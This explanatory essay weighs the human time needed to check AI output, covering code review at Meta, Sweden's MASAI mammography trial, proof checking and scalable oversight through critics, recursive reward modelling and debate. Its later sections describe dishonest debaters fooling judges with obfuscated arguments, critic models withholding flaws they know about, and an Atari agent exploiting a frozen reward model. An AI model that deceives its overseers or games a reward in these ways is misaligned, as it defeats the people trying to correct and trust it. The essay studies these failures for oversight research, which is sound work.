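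Even when a merge has no recorded review, a person has usually taken responsibility for accepting the code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an automated account approved only 54 merges, or 0.24% of those studied, and in 33 of them a person had already finished reviewing the change. The person who accepts the code may have read it on their own computer without leaving a comment, so the records can't show how closely they looked.

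### When skipping review makes sense

It can be reasonable to skip a review when errors are rare and easy to undo. A check is worth making only if:

**cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of catching it × harm avoided by catching it**

If a check costs $5 of a reviewer's time, 1% of items contain an error and the reviewer catches half of them, each error caught has to save more than $1,000 for checking to be worthwhile. Catching a mistake in a temporary file that the user can restore in seconds saves far less than that, while preventing the deletion of a customer database easily saves more. Some of the behaviour in Anthropic's figures fits this reasoning, since users examine plans closely, where a mistake could waste hours, and approve single commands with little scrutiny.

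Alex Moehring, a management researcher at Purdue University, suggests in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that firms may do better to fully automate decisions where the AI is confident and give people the harder cases. Many of the developers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed want something similar for code, with human approval only for important changes. This would shorten the queue, and because delays grow steeply near full capacity, even a small cut in arrivals can reduce them a lot. In the example of the reviewer who can complete 10 items a day, letting one item in ten skip review reduces arrivals from 9.5 to 8.55 a day and the average delay from two days to about 0.7.

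The argument for skipping some checks is weaker when someone else bears the consequences of an error. A busy examiner who approves a bad patent saves an hour, but the companies that later have to fight it in court bear the legal costs. The argument also depends on reviewers knowing which errors are easy to undo. The unreviewed changes to test and release files suggest that people do not always skip the safest items. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with major changes to live systems.

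Skipping review also works better as an open policy than as an unspoken habit. A company that decides not to review routine changes can still check a random sample of them, track the error rate and change the policy if it rises. If reviewers instead approve changes without reading them, the company's records list every change as reviewed, and its managers have no reason to look for the errors that got through.

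## When AI assistance does reduce the work

People save the most checking time when they can safely leave some items unread. Developers at Microsoft who used AI review tools were still responsible for reading every change, and they found it no easier to keep up. People can save time while still reading everything, as judges in the Pakistani trial probably did, but only by reading faster or writing less.

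Skipping items does not guarantee a saving, because the items people skip are usually the quick ones. Suppose people used to spend *t* minutes on each item. They now skip a share *u* and spend *t′* minutes on each of the rest, while the number of items grows by a factor *g*. Their total time falls only if:

**g(1 − u)t′ < t**

If people skip 40% of items and the volume stays the same, each remaining item can take up to 67% longer before the saving disappears. If the volume doubles, each remaining item has to take at least 17% less time than before for the total work not to increase.

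### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second reading finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 more per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,270 second readings. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need a second reader.

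Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If a scan scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading it without them. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so that the better readers would not be concentrated in one group.

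Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported these results:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult scans | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
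| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings per cancer found | 181 | 419 |

Readings fell by 44.2%, mainly because only 7.2% of the scans scored 10. The researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and send more scans to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together, but the share of scans sent to a meeting barely changed. The AI group had 83 more recalls, 76 more cancers detected and seven more false alarms, so nearly all the extra follow-up work appears to have gone to women who needed it.

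The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the AI's. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of these women.

An analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why a second reading of the low-scoring scans was of so little use. Lång and colleagues found one cancer for every 14 scans that scored 10, one for every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and one for roughly every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist reading only that last group would find about one cancer every 100 hours. A second reader would take even longer to find each additional cancer, because they would add only those the first reader had missed.

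Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not time them. They estimate that the reduction in readings for the first 80,000 women saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming every reading takes the same time. The second readings that radiologists skipped were of low-risk scans, which are probably quicker to read than average, so the time saved may well be less than 44%.

A screening programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so a better test is the number of *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence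 interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lower workload, and the confidence interval just excludes an increase that large. The trial is good evidence that dropping most second readings did not make screening much worse. It does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

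Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI also had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% for two readers. Sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the extra cancers may be of this kind, because the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the slowest-growing grade, from 67 to 100. But the AI group also had more aggressive triple-negative cancers (16 compared with 6), and no more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

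Two features of Swedish screening made the saving possible. The number of scans depends on how many women the programme invites, so AI could not increase it as it has increased the volume of code and court filings. Each scan also had two readers before AI was introduced, so there was a second reading to drop. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan. AI support raised cancer detection there by 13.8%, but it could not save work by removing a second reading.

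Such a programme could save reading time by letting AI clear some scans alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which nobody read the two thirds of scans that the AI rated low risk. Radiologists found 15% more cancers, but they also recalled nearly 15% more women, and each recall means more tests. Denmark had a better result with a less drastic change. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, readers' workload in the Danish national programme fell by 33.5% and recalls by about 20%. These figures do not come from a randomised trial, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

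All the MASAI radiologists worked at one centre with one AI system, and most were very experienced. Only those with more than two years of experience could read alone. England is now starting a much larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

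### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta's system for approving low-risk code changes is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Unlike the Swedish trial, it lets some items through with no human reader at all. A change written by an AI agent has to pass several layers of checks:

- Fixed rules exclude some kinds of code entirely, such as open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting law. They also exclude agents and tools that Meta has not approved for automatic merging.
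- A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product. Under the usual settings, the change must be among the safest 50% if it comes from a trusted source and the safest 20% otherwise.
- An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests.
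- Automated tests and similar checks have to give acceptable results.

If a change fails at any layer, it goes to a person. If it passes, it still waits for a set time before merging, so that someone can object. The rules for code written by people are stricter, and by default only the safest 5% of those changes qualify.

Some changes need even less checking. Engineers often write a small program to make the same mechanical edit, such as replacing an outdated function, in thousands of places. If the program involves no AI, people at Meta can review it once and let all its changes merge without looking at each one.

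Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes at Meta and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth that of other changes. If each change took five minutes to read, people would have needed about 27,600 hours to read everything RADAR merged. The time saved is probably less, because Meta might not have generated so many automated changes if people had to read them all.

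Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so the low incident rate does not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. The paper illustrates its risk model with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes cause ten incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes cause six and the other 9,000 cause four. The unflagged changes therefore have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate, even before review. RADAR's rules and AI reviewer select even more strictly.

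Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. They also calculate both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. This may make RADAR look safer if many of those changes never took effect. Meta could get a fairer comparison by having human reviewers check a random sample of the changes RADAR approves and counting the faults they find.

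A footnote in the paper may be more informative than the ratio. Experts examined every incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote's wording is awkward. That would suggest that skipping human review of these changes did little harm, but experts who already know what went wrong may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

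The paper also states that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". This cannot be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The reduction was about 77% (1 − 1/4.3) if the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or about 70% if it means that they took 3.3 times as long. The time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Both figures measure elapsed time rather than the hours reviewers worked.

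### Knowing where the errors are

Transpara and RADAR both depend on a score that separates safe items from risky ones. *The Checking Problem* measured how much such a signal helps on six financial paperwork tasks, including extracting the fees from a fund's terms and checking whether an account balances. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. People had to review 100% of the output with a plain tool, 49% with citations and stated confidence, and 44% with self-checking.

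The amount of review fell because people could start with the answers the tool was least sure of and stop at a cut-off. The tool did not become more accurate, as the plain version was right 96.2% of the time and the other two versions were each right 94.8%.

A confidence signal helps only if the errors are concentrated among the doubtful answers. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, reviewing half the output catches only half the errors, and the share that people have to review is:

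**share to review = 1 − (acceptable error rate / tool's error rate)**

If a tool is wrong 5.2% of the time and the limit is 1%, a firm has to check 81% of the output. The formula also suggests that checking 100% of the plain tool's output is somewhat more than necessary. With an error rate of 3.8%, a firm could leave a random quarter of the output unread and still average about 1% errors. But it would first have to check a good deal of output to learn the error rate.

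Confidence was only modestly informative in these tests. *The Checking Problem* scored it by the area under the curve, which Tuttle and colleagues also used for sepsis scores. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the average was 0.63 with citations and 0.65 with self-checking. For summaries of real company filings it was 0.52, so a reviewer who relied on the tool's confidence to decide which answers to leave unchecked would have chosen almost at random.

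The paper shows how easily a company can underestimate the checking a tool will need. Someone who already knows where the errors are can choose the cut-off that would just have met the limit. With that cut-off, only 37.5% of the plain tool's output needed review, but the actual burden was 100%, about 2.7 times as much. A reviewer has to choose the cut-off before knowing where the errors are, so the researcher set it on half of the cases and applied it to the other half.

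Hindsight was much less misleading for the tool with citations, at 40% against 49% in practice. For the self-checking tool, the hindsight figure was 47%, higher than the 44% that people would have reviewed in practice, probably because the cut-off let too many errors through. The paper calls self-checking the only version that broke the error limit, but citations alone also broke it in 3 of 20 set-ups, compared with 4 of 20 for self-checking. A difference of one set-up is too small to show that self-checking makes the output less safe.

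The results measure the share of output that people review, not the time they spend reviewing it, and doubtful answers probably take longer than average to check. Four of the six tasks also used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones, so a firm may have to check more than these figures suggest.

An error in the study's answer key shows a limit of automatic checking. The key misclassified a client, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Several layers of automated checks missed the error because they tested whether the results matched the key. The researcher found it only after noticing that a result looked implausible.

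### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can use proof-checking software to skip nearly all of the reading. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a precise statement and then a proof of it. Whether the author is careful, careless or an AI system, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Suppose an AI system writes a proof ten million lines long. At one second per line, a person would need almost 2,800 hours to read it, well over a year of full-time work. If a program checks the steps, nobody has to read them.

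People would still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. If the file defined "prime" incorrectly, for instance, the program could accept every step of a proof that wasn't about prime numbers. Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but a longer proof adds hardly any reading.

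Mathematicians usually agree on what a well-known theorem says, but with software, someone first has to decide which properties of the program to prove. If a bank wanted a proof that its payment program never sends the same payment twice, it would have to state exactly what counts as the same payment.

A proof about software can also cover much less than people may assume from the word "verified". For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still crash on larger inputs, or give wrong answers on inputs of any size. A company that relies on the program has to read the statement of what was proved closely enough to notice these limits.

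Most of the work that people check has no formal definition of correctness. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes advice to a patient good or a court ruling fair. But part of a task may be formal enough for a machine to check completely, such as whether a change to a program can corrupt its memory. That leaves people more time to check the rest.

### What it costs to skip items safely

An organisation that wants to leave some items unread needs a reliable way to choose them, and has to test it on its own cases. The MASAI researchers set the threshold for the highest-risk group using the scores of the women they were screening. A hospital with different equipment or patients would have to do this again, and Lång and colleagues say hospitals that adopt AI would also need to monitor its performance. Each time, people have to judge a sample of cases, so they do extra checking before the AI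 saves them any work.

The items that people do read need evidence that is quick to check. Producing this evidence adds little time, since the average response in *The Checking Problem* took 9.7 seconds without citations and 11.9 seconds with them. But some conclusions have no short piece of evidence behind them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, which would leave people with the questions that no test or quotation can settle.

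Mistakes in skipped items should also be easy to undo. Meta releases many changes in stages, monitors the results and can reverse a change that causes trouble. This requires staff to monitor the results, slower releases and a means of recovery that the original failure cannot destroy. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its backup. A missed cancer can't be undone this way, which is a good reason for Sweden to have kept one radiologist reading every scan.

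Authors can save reviewers time by checking their own work first. Meta's coding agent builds and tests its changes before submitting them, and tries again if something fails. Changes from a given type of task can merge without human review only after that type has gone 60 days with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Reviewers therefore spend time establishing that a type of task is safe before they can stop reading its results. When the author is a person, checking takes the author's time instead, so total hours fall only if authors find their own mistakes faster than reviewers would.

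Finally, someone has to audit the items that nobody reads. If a random sample of *n* skipped items contains no errors, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the error rate among all skipped items is below:

**3 / n**

Auditors have to check about 300 items without finding an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At five minutes each, checking 3,000 items takes 250 hours. The auditors also have to be skilled enough to recognise an error, and some errors take years to appear. The MASAI researchers had to follow more than 100,000 women for at least two years to learn how many cancers screening had missed.

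The size of the audit sample depends on how rare errors should be and hardly at all on how many items people skip. Auditing 3,000 changes would cancel out all the work saved by a company that skips reviewing 3,000, but it would cover less than 1% of the changes RADAR has merged.

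## What scalable oversight schemes ask of the human judge

Scalable oversight is for work in which a person often can't recognise an error, whereas an auditor who samples code changes or mammograms usually can. Three well-known methods are critics, recursive reward modelling and debate. In each, the person judges something smaller than the work itself.

Researchers designed these methods mainly for training, where the person's judgement becomes a reward that makes some behaviour more likely. If the person mistakenly approves a bad answer, the model can learn to give more answers like it.

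### Critics

A critic model reads a question and another model's answer, then writes an objection to the answer. The person decides whether the objection is right and rates the answer accordingly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, write that fully checking code or factual claims "requires a lot of effort and expertise". They assume that judging the objection is easier than judging the answer, since "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs".

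In one example, an answer describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the objection is that the setting is a video game. A person can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story, which is much quicker than reading the whole story to look for mistakes.

The method doesn't fix how many judgements a person makes or how long each one takes. The number of judgements depends on how often the critic objects, and Saunders and colleagues made their critic write an objection even when the answer was perfect. The same model also estimates whether an answer has any flaw and whether an objection is valid. A developer can use those estimates to decide which objections reach a person, with the same trade-off as in setting a hospital's alert threshold.

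One critique can also contain several claims. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes critics that attach comments to quotations from an answer. In the study, contractors assessed whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. A critique can correctly describe a serious bug and also include an invented one, so the judge has to check both.

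A judge who rejects a correct objection rewards the model for a flawed answer, and one who accepts a false objection penalizes it for a sound answer. The judge may also never hear about some flaws. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge about an answer's flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

Building the critic also takes human time. Saunders and colleagues released a dataset with tens of thousands of human-written critiques, corrections and ratings of critiques. The time spent on this work counts toward the verification burden as part of the time needed to run and correct the tool.

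### Recursive reward modelling

A *reward model* learns from a person's feedback to predict how that person would rate an outcome. An AI agent then trains to score well on those predictions, so the person doesn't have to rate everything it does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive* reward modelling, in which a person first trains a helper this way on a simple task. The helper then assists the person in evaluating a more capable agent, which can help evaluate the next one.

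Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Rating its work is "very difficult and expensive", since a person would need to read the whole book first. Instead, helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. The person reads their reports and decides how good the novel is.

Leike and colleagues write that as the chain of helpers grows, "the user plays a smaller and smaller part of the overall workload". The user's hours can still rise while their share of the work falls. If the total work of evaluation grows from 100 hours to 10,000 and the user's share falls from 50% to 2%, the user's time rises from 50 hours to 200.

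The person also has to train the helpers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a novel takes ten hours and reading the helpers' reports takes one. If five helpers each need 1,000 human ratings at ten minutes per rating, training them takes 833 hours, and the method saves time overall only from the 93rd novel on. Leike and colleagues give no figure for the feedback needed, and treat it as an open question whether people could supply enough "within a realistic budget".

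The agent can make mistakes in any part of the work that nobody evaluates. If no helper checks whether the plot contradicts itself, the agent isn't rewarded for avoiding contradictions. Leike and colleagues suggest having one helper propose a list of what to evaluate and another point out what the list is missing.

They also don't know whether errors accumulate from one helper to the next. If each of five stages in a chain is right 95% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the final evaluation is right only about 77% of the time. Helpers that look for one another's mistakes could do much better.

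### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

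"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees this one line of argument and doesn't have to read a full comparison of the two places.

The same approach can reduce how much of a huge calculation the judge has to check. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Its opponent says which half has the wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 30 halvings, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract some counts and check whether that number is prime.

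An AI agent that acts in the world needs a separate debate for each action, and the human judge must give a verdict on each debate. Irving and colleagues consider running every debate twice so that each system can speak first, which would double the judge's reading.

They discuss several ways the judge could go wrong. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements in a debate but lose track over a hundred. The suggested remedies include training judges and taking a majority vote, which multiplies the human time needed. When a question is too hard to settle, they consider it fine for the systems to admit this, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

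"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment suggesting that lies will tend to exploit the judge's weak points. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The classifier's ordinary mistakes were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. A judge's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how often debaters will fool the judge.

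### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving and colleagues' mathematical results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) replaced this assumption with a more realistic limit on the honest debater. They start from the cost of human time, calling it "clearly prohibitively expensive" to have experts read an entire AI-written contract to produce a single training example.

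In the simplest version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, one system writes out every step of its reasoning, a second system names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that the number of questions put to people stays constant however many steps there are, provided that people would always give the same answer to the same question.

People's answers vary, so the paper also has a version in which each answer is partly random. In one example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the first system leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the second system objects, the question goes to human raters. The first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

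The number of human answers then grows with the square of a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. With *K* = 1, shifting the probability of every answer by at most one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most about one point. The published procedure collects this many answers when the second system objects to a step that depends on human judgement:

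**human answers = 192 × (150K)² × log 100**

For *K* = 1 this comes to about 20 million, using natural logarithms. That figure is unsuitable for budgeting, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. But it shows that "a constant number" of human judgements, which means one that doesn't grow with the length of the argument, can still be very large.

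The result also depends on several assumptions:

- A person could in principle have checked every step of the argument, given enough time.
- The debaters can predict human answers very accurately.
- The conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. For an argument of 10,000 steps, *K* has to be well below 100 for the method to save any human judgements.
- Judges vary at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

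Humans make all of these judgements during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs but nobody judges it, and users trust the first system's answer unless the second objects. An organisation would still need to decide who handles the answers the second system objects to.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work in a different way, because "human time is typically one of the most expensive resources". They count how many bits (ones and zeros) the judge has to read from the question and the debate. If a computation consists of *s* simple logical operations, the judge needs at most:

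**bits read = log₂(s) + 3**

Most of these bits locate the alleged mistake, and the last three are the result of the disputed operation and its two inputs. A computation of a billion operations therefore needs about 33 bits.

The paper concludes that a judge needs only around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however difficult it is. That is a little too optimistic, because the number of bits depends on how many operations it takes to judge the debate. If the number of operations is the square of the question's length, the judge needs about 43 bits, which is still very few.

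These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists as open problems whether the count stays low under realistic limits and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debates that divide a question into smaller and smaller parts have a weakness known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest system claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can detect with a quick test that the claim is false. The dishonest system then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent can infer that one of these claims is wrong, but would have to factor the number to identify which, and that could take far too long. If the opponent guesses, the debate will probably end on a true claim, and the judge will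 reward the dishonest system.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that this also happened in earlier experiments. The 2023 method avoids it by making the first system write out its whole argument. For a large code change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works. The 2025 method avoids the problem without requiring so much writing:

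1. The *prover* splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The estimator can give low probabilities to a doubtful set of subclaims without finding the flaw, and the prover gains little unless it can show that a particular probability is wrong. When the argument is about a pull request, the last dispute might be over which version of a software library the live product uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

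An honest prover is sure to do well only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Then *ρ* is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing.

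Stability also determines how many debates people have to judge. With *d* rounds, training needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ debates to get a useful signal. If an opponent instead challenges one of *q* subclaims at random in each round, training needs about *q*ᵈ. With five rounds, eight subclaims and *ρ* = 4, people would judge about 1,000 debates instead of 33,000. At six minutes per final judgement, that would take about 100 hours instead of 3,300.

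In a strict proof, one wrong step ruins the conclusion, so *ρ* equals the number of subclaims and this saving disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and debate only the less exact claims.

The reward for each round is *ρ* times that for the round before, so that an honest prover can make up for earlier losses. In the example above, the final comparison with human judgement carries about 1,000 times the weight of the first round. This weighting makes systematic mistakes by the judge especially dangerous. The guarantee applies on average, so even a good judge may pick the wrong side on some questions.

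The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the 2025 paper corrects an error in its main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods in which an AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent.

### What the query counts leave out

In the formula for the verification burden, these results limit the number of items that reach a person in each debate, but not the total number, which also depends on how many debates the training needs. Even with one six-minute judgement per debate, 100,000 debates would take 10,000 hours to judge.

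The counts also leave out most of the reading time. In the caffeine example, deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw counts as one query, although it could take an expert an hour. The 2023 paper includes the length of a query in the judge's computing time, but a person may also need background that the query doesn't contain. In a contract, the meaning of one sentence can depend on a definition 50 pages earlier.

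Judges who disagree also add work. The 2023 paper counts repeated answers to the same question, but not the time an organisation spends writing instructions for judges, settling complaints about their decisions or correcting a model that learned from bad ones. A developer needs to measure that time to turn a query count into a staffing plan, though leaving it out doesn't invalidate the theorems.

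### A critic at work

Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 2%, or 200, are flawed. A critic objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones, and each objection takes a person six minutes to check. People therefore receive 160 correct objections and 980 false ones a day, so about one in seven is right.

Without the critic, people might check a random 5% of the answers at ten minutes each, or check everything. The table assumes they recognise every flaw they come across.

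| | With the critic | Random 5% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items checked per day | 1,140 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Hours per day | 114 | 83 | 1,667 |
| Flaws found | 160 | 10 | 200 |
| Hours per flaw found | 0.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Hours if output doubles | 228 | 167 | 3,333 |

An organisation that used to check a random 5% now spends 31 more hours a day checking and finds 16 times as many flaws. One that used to check everything saves over 90% of its checking time but misses 40 flaws a day.

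False objections take up 98 of the 114 hours. If the critic objected to only 1% of sound answers, checking its objections would take about 26 hours, far less than checking the random sample. The objections would still be quicker to check at any rate below about 6.9%.

If output doubles, so do the objections. Suppose the organisation still has only 114 hours a day and checks half of the objections. It finds the same 160 flaws as before, but there are now 400 flaws, so the number it misses rises from 40 to 240. It can still estimate the flaw rate from a random sample of 500 answers, but checking that sample still finds only about ten flaws.

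The results are worse if judges make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of the correct objections and accept 10% of the false ones, they catch 128 flaws and reject 98 sound answers. With three judges per objection and a majority vote, they would catch about 143 flaws and reject about 27 sound answers, but the time would rise to 342 hours. This improvement requires the judges to make their mistakes independently, as with several AI code reviewers.

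### Longer tasks make larger items

Six minutes per objection may be reasonable for a short answer, but AI systems now take on much longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

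A longer task usually gives the reviewer more to read and more decisions to understand. In OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts needed 109 minutes to review work that takes 404 minutes to do, or about 27% as long. At that ratio, a 27-hour task would take more than seven hours to review. The ratio may well differ for longer tasks. Good automated tests would lower it, while interdependent parts could raise it.

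Critics also have more to object to in longer tasks. Suppose a critic makes a false objection to 10% of sound one-hour pieces of work. If a 27-hour task is like 27 such pieces and the false objections are independent, about 94% of sound results will get at least one, with an average of 2.7 per task. The judge can then no longer accept most sound work just because the critic didn't object to it. The total number of objections need not rise if the AI does the same amount of work in fewer, larger tasks, but people can also hand over more work to an AI that can handle longer tasks.

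Debate could help a great deal by keeping the judge's work from growing much as tasks get longer. If two systems can keep halving a dispute, a task 27 times as long needs only about five more halvings. This requires the last claim to be small and to make sense on its own. A claim about a library's version number meets this condition, but a claim that a program's overall design will be hard to maintain probably doesn't.

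Time horizons are only a rough measure of item size. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's working times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

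People may also give AI much shorter tasks in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Most items that reach a reviewer today are probably much smaller than the headline horizon suggests, but they are likely to grow.

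### Training an AI judge on a sample

The best reply to these calculations is that people don't have to judge every item. Irving and colleagues accepted from the start that "We may lack enough human time to judge every debate". They proposed having people judge some debates and training a model to predict those verdicts, which could then judge most of the rest. They expect this model to need less training data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

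In the critic example, suppose people judge 10,000 objections to train an AI judge. At six minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours, about as long as people would spend checking every objection for nine days. After that, the AI judge can handle 1,140 objections a day or 1,140,000 without more human judgements, so human work no longer has to grow with output. Developers already use human feedback in much this way when they train reward models.

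For this to work, the sampled judgements have to generalise, so that the AI judge is also right about items nobody has judged. Leike and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are usually most reliable on material like their training data. An AI judge trained on objections to one-hour tasks may do worse on 27-hour tasks, which can go wrong in new ways. Debate may make generalising easier, because the old judgements remain useful if disputes about long tasks end in the same kinds of small claim as disputes about short ones.

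The AI judge also has to stay accurate while other systems are trained to score well with it. In an Atari example from Leike and colleagues, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted performance kept rising while its real score fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. People therefore need to keep judging new behaviour during training, and their workload depends more on how quickly the AI systems change than on how many answers those systems give.

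The human judgements must also be mostly right. An AI judge trained on many of them can average out random errors, but it will learn any mistake that most of the human judges share. If people consistently prefer fluent wrong arguments to awkward correct ones, the AI judge will apply the same preference to every item.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI judges are still weak on certain questions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the models METR tested did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Both tasks are open-ended, and an AI judge may do much better on the narrow claims that a good debate produces.

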